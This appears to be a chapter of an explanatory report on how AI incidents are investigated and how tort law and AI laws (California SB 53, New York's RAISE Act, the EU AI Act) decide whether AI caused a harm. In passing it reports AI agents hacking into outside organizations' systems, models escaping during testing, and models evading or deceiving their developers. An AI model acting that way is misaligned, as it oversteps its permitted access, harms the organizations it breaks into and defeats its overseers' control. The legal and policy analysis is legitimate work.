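Investigators often have a stake in the answer, because the people who know a system best are usually those who built, ran or supervised it. Governments set up the task force on the 2003 blackout, but NERC supplied much of the expertise. NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) lists people from utilities among its investigators and acknowledges more than 100 other volunteers. The task force found that NERC had no structural independence from the industry it represented. One leader of the work on the electric system came from the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which had approved the Midwest's divided reliability arrangements after NERC provisionally endorsed them.

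The final report nevertheless criticized NERC's standards and audits. It also recommended funding NERC independently of the companies it oversees (ACHR News, 2004). The report's criticism of the industry is more convincing because it came partly from insiders, but outsiders might have asked harder questions about the regulators.

After the Flash Crash, the SEC and CFTC examined a market that they supervised. Kirilenko worked at the CFTC, and his study depended on confidential trading records that few outsiders could check. CME Group had a commercial reason to defend both its customer and its exchange. The prosecutors' case against Sarao looked more important if his spoofing had helped crash the market. This may help explain why each emphasized a different cause, but it doesn't prove any of them wrong.

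Anthropic's July explanation, an operational failure, was the more comfortable one for the company because an operational failure is easier to fix than a misaligned model. Replacing it in September with a less flattering explanation makes the new account more credible. But the new account also serves Anthropic's interests. It reports that the latest models behave better, which helps to sell them, and it supports the company's call for the industry to pace AI development.

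Anthropic has agreed to let METR investigate independently for an initial eight weeks, with access to transcripts and to employees who may share confidential information. Such agreements can let the company limit what is published. Anthropic had the right to veto publication of *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), although it removed nothing. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. As a result, readers cannot check much of the reasoning behind METR's conclusions.

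OpenAI also let outsiders investigate after its models entered Hugging Face's systems. Two investigators from METR and one from Redwood Research worked on OpenAI's premises for a total of six days, according to beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, notes that OpenAI defined the period they examined. A company that chooses the period can exclude an early cause without withholding any documents. METR (2026) adds that it edited the report in response to OpenAI's comments, including for emphasis and tone, and did not see OpenAI's own report before publication.

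SE Gyges argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that METR is too close to Anthropic to be a check on it. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research center with some of those employees. Gyges thinks an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit. Disclosing the problem doesn't remove it, and Anthropic can still end the arrangement.

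The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically, and wants independent researchers to investigate the most serious ones or at least review them in depth. With transcripts alone, METR could check what the models did in the Claude incidents, but not what they would have done under other instructions. In July, Anthropic said it was discussing a review that would include access to run the models involved. With that access, METR could repeat the replays and choose for itself which factor to change.

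## How much must AI contribute before the law counts it as a cause?

An investigation can find several causes that each made some difference, but officials and judges usually have to give a yes-or-no answer on whether a developer must report an incident or is legally responsible for the deaths. Recent AI laws in California, New York and the European Union (EU) each describe how much AI must contribute. Their wording resembles that of tort law, where judges have argued over shared causes for more than a century.

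### Three tests from tort law

Courts start with the but-for test, under which claimants normally have to show that, more likely than not, the harm would not have happened without AI. In the invented records of attacks on power grids, suppose that attacks during heatwaves black out a city 20 times in 100 with ordinary tools and 30 times in 100 with AI. If AI never prevents a blackout and nothing else differs between the groups, the chance that a given blackout needed AI is (30 − 20) / 30, or 33%, so a claim against the developer fails. If AI amplifies the heat's effect and the second figure is 60, the chance is 67%, and the claim passes this test.

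When two causes were each enough to produce the harm, the but-for test has the unwelcome result that neither counts as a cause. The leading American case is *Anderson v. Minneapolis, St. Paul & Sault Ste. Marie Railway*, which the Minnesota Supreme Court decided in 1920. A fire started by a railway engine had merged with other fires and burned Anderson's property, which the other fires might have burned anyway. The trial judge told the jury to find against the railway if its fire was a "material or substantial element" in the damage, and the Supreme Court upheld the verdict. It declined to follow an 1898 Wisconsin decision that had let a railway escape liability because nobody was responsible for the other fire. That part of the ruling matters for the blackout because nobody is responsible for a heatwave.

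The "substantial factor" test grew out of such cases. The American Law Institute, a body of lawyers and judges that summarizes the common law, adopted the phrase in its early summaries of tort law and later dropped it as a test of factual causation. Some courts had used it to count causes that fail the but-for test, and others to reject causes that pass it but seem too small. California still uses the test, and its standard jury instruction describes a substantial factor as one that a reasonable person would consider to have contributed to the harm and that is more than remote or trivial. An optional sentence in the instruction excludes conduct if the same harm would have occurred without it. Judges omit that sentence when two independent causes were each enough to produce the harm.

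British courts use a standard called material contribution, under which a factor must have played a significant part in a harm but need not be its only cause. In *Bonnington Castings v Wardlaw* (1956), a foundry worker had developed a lung disease from breathing silica dust. Most of the dust came from a source that his employer could not have controlled, and some came from grinders with faulty dust extraction. The worker could not show that he would have stayed healthy without the dust from the grinders, but he won because it had contributed materially to the disease. Lord Reid treated any contribution above a trivial one as material, so a "significant" part can be quite small.

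### California's "materially contribute"

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers the developers of "frontier models", which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. According to the copy of the act in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's development, storage, use or deployment of such a model will "materially contribute" to one of two outcomes. These are death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. The harm must arise from a single incident in which a frontier model does at least one of the following:

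- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- evades the control of its developer or user

The act does not define "materially". If judges borrowed the meaning from *Bonnington*, any contribution above a trivial one would be enough. If they borrowed California's jury instruction with its optional sentence, a contribution would not count if the same harm would have happened without it. The definition also uses "material" for the size of the risk as well as the size of the contribution. An unlikely event might therefore fail the first requirement even if AI would contribute a great deal to it, and a likely one might fail the second if AI's contribution would be very small.

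The developer's conduct must contribute materially to the harm, and that conduct includes storing the model. If thieves copied a poorly guarded model and used it to make a weapon, the developer could therefore have contributed without ever releasing the model. A harm can still meet the definition when other causes, such as old electrical transformers or a heatwave, also contributed.

Information that a model gives out does not count if people can get it "in a substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model". The last five words prevent a developer from making the circular excuse that a competitor's model gives the same answer. But once somebody has posted a model's answer on a public website, the website is a source too, so the exclusion could cover more information as people publish what models tell them. The phrase "substantially similar form" is also open to argument.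 If a model assembles a plan for a weapon from facts scattered over 40 scientific papers, the plan arguably is not available in a substantially similar form, even though the facts are public. The exclusion covers only information, so it would not protect the developer of a system that carried out an attack itself.

The act also excludes harm that a model causes "in combination with other software" if the model did not materially contribute. This adds little to the definition, which already requires a material contribution, but it clarifies that harm does not count merely because attackers ran a model alongside ordinary hacking tools. It also implies that such harm can count if the model contributed enough. A third exclusion covers lawful activity of the federal government, regardless of how much AI contributed.

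### New York's two versions

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and an amended version on March 27, 2026. The amended act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* says the act defines catastrophic risk the same way California does. The definitions may differ slightly, because Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) quotes an additional condition that models evading control must do so "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". California's SB 53 applies those words to models that deceive their developers, in a separate definition, and they would be circular in the definition of catastrophic risk itself.

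The earlier version used the term "critical harm", which meant death or serious injury for at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that this version prohibited large developers from deploying a model that would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". It also required a yearly independent audit. The amendment lowered the casualty threshold but removed the prohibition and the audit. A judgment about what AI might cause could have kept a model off the market under the earlier version, but now it mainly affects what a developer has to publish and report. The amendment also cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million.

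### Harm "in its concrete form"

The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly leads to" certain harms, including death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Under the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act*, issued in September 2025, companies should find a causal link if the harm probably would not have happened "in its concrete form" without the incident or malfunction.

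This is a but-for test with a fixed description of the harm. It deals with preemption, because a blackout at three o'clock counts as a different harm from one at five o'clock. It also covers cases in which AI made the harm worse. If the criminals could have caused only an evening's blackout with ordinary tools, the three-day blackout is a different concrete harm, and the AI system was a but-for cause of it.

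The draft doesn't say how much detail the description should include. If the description includes the exact time, a spelling correction that delayed the attack by one minute also changed the harm. The phrase also doesn't resolve true overdetermination. If the attack and the heat were each enough to cause the blackout and struck at the same moment, the same blackout would have happened at the same time without the attack, however detailed the description.

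Under the draft, causation can be indirect, and in all of its examples a human decision links the AI system to the harm. For instance, an AI system misreads a scan, and a physician who relies on that reading chooses the wrong treatment. The Commission limits indirect causation to systems that people use as intended or misuse in reasonably foreseeable ways, and it excludes incidents that result from users' unexpected errors. A developer could therefore argue that a physician's blind trust in the system's reading was not foreseeable.

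The counterfactual test removes the incident or malfunction but leaves the AI system in place. The draft describes an incident as an unplanned deviation in performance. An AI system that writes attack code on request has arguably performed as its user wanted, so the test may have nothing to remove.

### The blackout under each test

If the criminals could not have attacked the grid without the AI system, the result of each test depends on what the engineers find.

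| What the engineers find | Plain but-for test | Harm "in its concrete form" | Substantial factor or material contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| The grid could have withstood any two of the three pressures | Cause | Cause | Cause |
| Any two of the three pressures were enough | Not a cause | Cause if the timing or extent would have differed | Probably a cause |
| Attack and heat were each enough and struck together | Not a cause | Not a cause | Cause, following *Anderson* |
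| The attack was enough, and the heat would have acted two hours later | Depends on the description | Cause | Cause |

The second row is harder than *Anderson* because the attack was not enough by itself to cause the harm. It was a necessary element of a sufficient set of conditions (a NESS condition), so it would count as a cause under the American Law Institute's latest summary, though not in every court.

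If the criminals could have carried out the attack without AI, whether AI counts as a cause may depend on timing. Suppose writing the code by hand would have taken them another month. The attack would then have come in mild weather and the old transformers would have held, so AI would be a but-for cause of the blackout even though it only saved the group time. If the system only tidied up finished code, the developer should not be liable under any test.

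Passing a causal test is not enough to bring the blackout under the AI laws. Two hundred people died, four times California's minimum, but the criminals chose the target, ran the attack and opened the breakers themselves, so the attack had meaningful human oversight. It involved no weapon on California's list, and the model did not evade anyone's control. On a plain reading, SB 53's definition and New York's both exclude the blackout, however much the AI system contributed. If the criminals had given an AI agent the name of the city and left it to work alone, the same deaths would probably count.

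The EU guidance would not cover the criminals' AI system either, because it applies only to "high-risk" systems, which have certain sensitive uses, such as serving as a safety component in the supply of electricity. If the blackout had instead begun with an AI scheduling system that cut the utility's reserves too far, that system could well be high-risk. But the Act limits reporting where other EU laws already require equivalent reports. The draft applies this limit to electricity, so the provider (the company that developed the system or sells it under its own name) would have to report only breaches of fundamental rights. The draft's example is a system that systematically cuts off power to low-income areas. The other laws would still require the utility to notify the authorities of the blackout within 24 hours, but they concern disruptions to essential services in general.

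### Who has to report, and when?

| Law | Causal wording | Time allowed for a report |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | "materially contribute" | 15 days after discovery |
| RAISE Act | "materially contribute" | 72 hours after the developer has grounds for a reasonable belief |
| EU, high-risk systems | "directly or indirectly leads to" | 15 days, or 10 for a death and 2 for critical infrastructure |
| EU, the most capable general-purpose models | "serious incidents", without a separate definition in the Act | "without undue delay" |

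Both American laws also require developers to disclose an incident to a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A report to California's Office of Emergency Services needs little information about causes. It must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the developer was using the model internally.

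Article 73 of the EU AI Act sets a lower standard of proof than a court would. A provider must report an incident as soon as it establishes a causal link or "the reasonable likelihood of such a link". A 33% chance that a blackout would not have happened without AI would be too low to prove causation in court, but it might well count as a reasonable likelihood.

The Act called for guidance on this article by August 2, 2025, but the Commission does not seem to have published a final version. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) is dated September 26, 2025, and invited comments until November 7. Latham & Watkins, in *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025), expected the final version to apply from August 2, 2026.

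The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments that changed the timetable of the EU's AI Act, took effect on July 27, 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The amended text, in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), keeps August 2, 2026 as the starting date for the reporting duty in Article 73 but postpones the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. Those rules now apply from December 2, 2027 for uses such as electricity supply, recruitment and credit scoring, and from August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as lifts and toys. The reporting duty is therefore in force but seems to have little to apply to before December 2027.

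Regulators are now testing the separate duty for general-purpose models, which has applied since August 2025. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* (2026) reports that OpenAI filed no formal report on an incident known as "RubyGems", although the EU's AI Office knew about it and was in contact with the company. The article adds that the Act is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be to require a report. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that the EU is investigating both OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that hacked outside organizations, and that it is unclear whether the Act covers models that escape during testing. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that OpenAI's intrusion into Hugging Face was reportable but that future incidents may not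 be.

### Preserving the evidence

A causal test is of little use if the evidence has been lost. Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to investigate a serious incident after reporting it, but the provider may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes without first informing the authorities.

The draft guidance lists changes that could break this rule, including updating the software involved, overwriting training data, switching off monitoring tools and modifying log files. Anthropic could replay the Claude incidents and measure the effect of a missing notice because it still had the models and the records. If it had retrained a model without keeping a copy, nobody could have rerun the original.

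The duty is limited, since a provider only has to inform the authorities before going ahead and does not need their permission. Article 73 also requires corrective action, and a company with a dangerous fault in a running system will want to fix it within hours. Keeping an exact copy of the old version would resolve most of the conflict between fixing the system and preserving evidence, though the article does not explicitly require a copy. The Digital Omnibus also lets the AI Office order companies to retain data and documents about the systems it supervises, when it needs them to check compliance with the Act.

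SB 53's reporting rules contain no similar duty. American courts can penalize a company for destroying evidence, but only if the company should have expected a lawsuit at the time.

### Which catastrophes fall outside?

The clearest omission is harm that accumulates slowly. California and New York both require a single incident, so a series of smaller disruptions that together weaken society would not count until one event crossed the threshold by itself. If AI-assisted fraud ruined a million people over ten years, the losses could far exceed $1 billion without any single incident coming close. The EU's definition has no minimum number of deaths and no single-incident rule, but it still depends on an identifiable incident or malfunction.

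Harm is harder to classify when many models contributed to it. Suppose the criminals used ten companies' models, each of which supplied a tenth of the help, and any eight would have been enough. Removing one model would change nothing, so none is a but-for cause, and each company could call its own tenth immaterial. A court that followed the reasoning behind NESS would count all ten, because each belongs to a sufficient group of eight. Risk assessments made in advance have the same problem, because each developer in a long series might reasonably judge its own small addition immaterial, however much the total grows.

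AI can also do harm through institutions, as when AI-ranked posts on social media erode trust in health authorities and more people die in an epidemic. The ranking system worked as designed, so there is no malfunction to report in Europe, and neither American list includes its conduct. The EU's concept of indirect causation is broader than the American definitions, because it covers harm that follows when an AI output misleads a physician or a bank relies on a faulty credit score. But it works best when the harm follows in a few steps from one wrong output.

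Victims in all these cases could still sue under ordinary tort law. They would have to meet the causal tests without a mandatory report, while the developer held most of the evidence.

### A narrow test or a broad one?

Supporters of a narrow test can argue that a developer should not be held responsible for harm that others would have done anyway. Almost every large crime now involves software, so a test that any small contribution can meet would also make the developers of word processors and search engines contributors. Companies might then withhold useful tools or send regulators too many reports. The Commission's draft raises the worry about excessive reporting for breaches of fundamental rights, and wants only serious cases reported so that authorities are not flooded with information that needs no action. California's legislature likewise said it wanted to track the most advanced systems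 without burdening smaller companies whose systems are less advanced.

One argument for a broad test is that little is known at first. A developer with 72 hours, or even 15 days, to report an incident can't run the simulations and replays needed to apply a but-for test. If it must report only what it has proved, it will report late or never, and regulators will miss patterns that no single company can see. A strict but-for test would also let a company argue that the harm would have happened anyway with another company's equally dangerous model.

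Much of this disagreement disappears if the test is stricter when the consequences are greater. A needless report takes some staff time, and according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission has made clear that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. A wrong finding of liability could cost a company billions. So it is reasonable to require reports and preserve evidence whenever AI may have contributed more than trivially, but to demand much stronger proof before making anyone pay. For liability, the but-for test should remain the starting point, with an exception like the one in *Anderson* for causes that were each enough to produce the harm alone.

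Article 73 partly follows this approach by accepting a reasonable likelihood of a causal link. SB 53 mostly does not, because except when a model deceives its developer, it requires a report only after someone has died or been injured, or a catastrophic risk has become actual harm. Since nobody was hurt when Anthropic's models broke into real companies' systems, Anthropic probably had no duty under SB 53 to report it.
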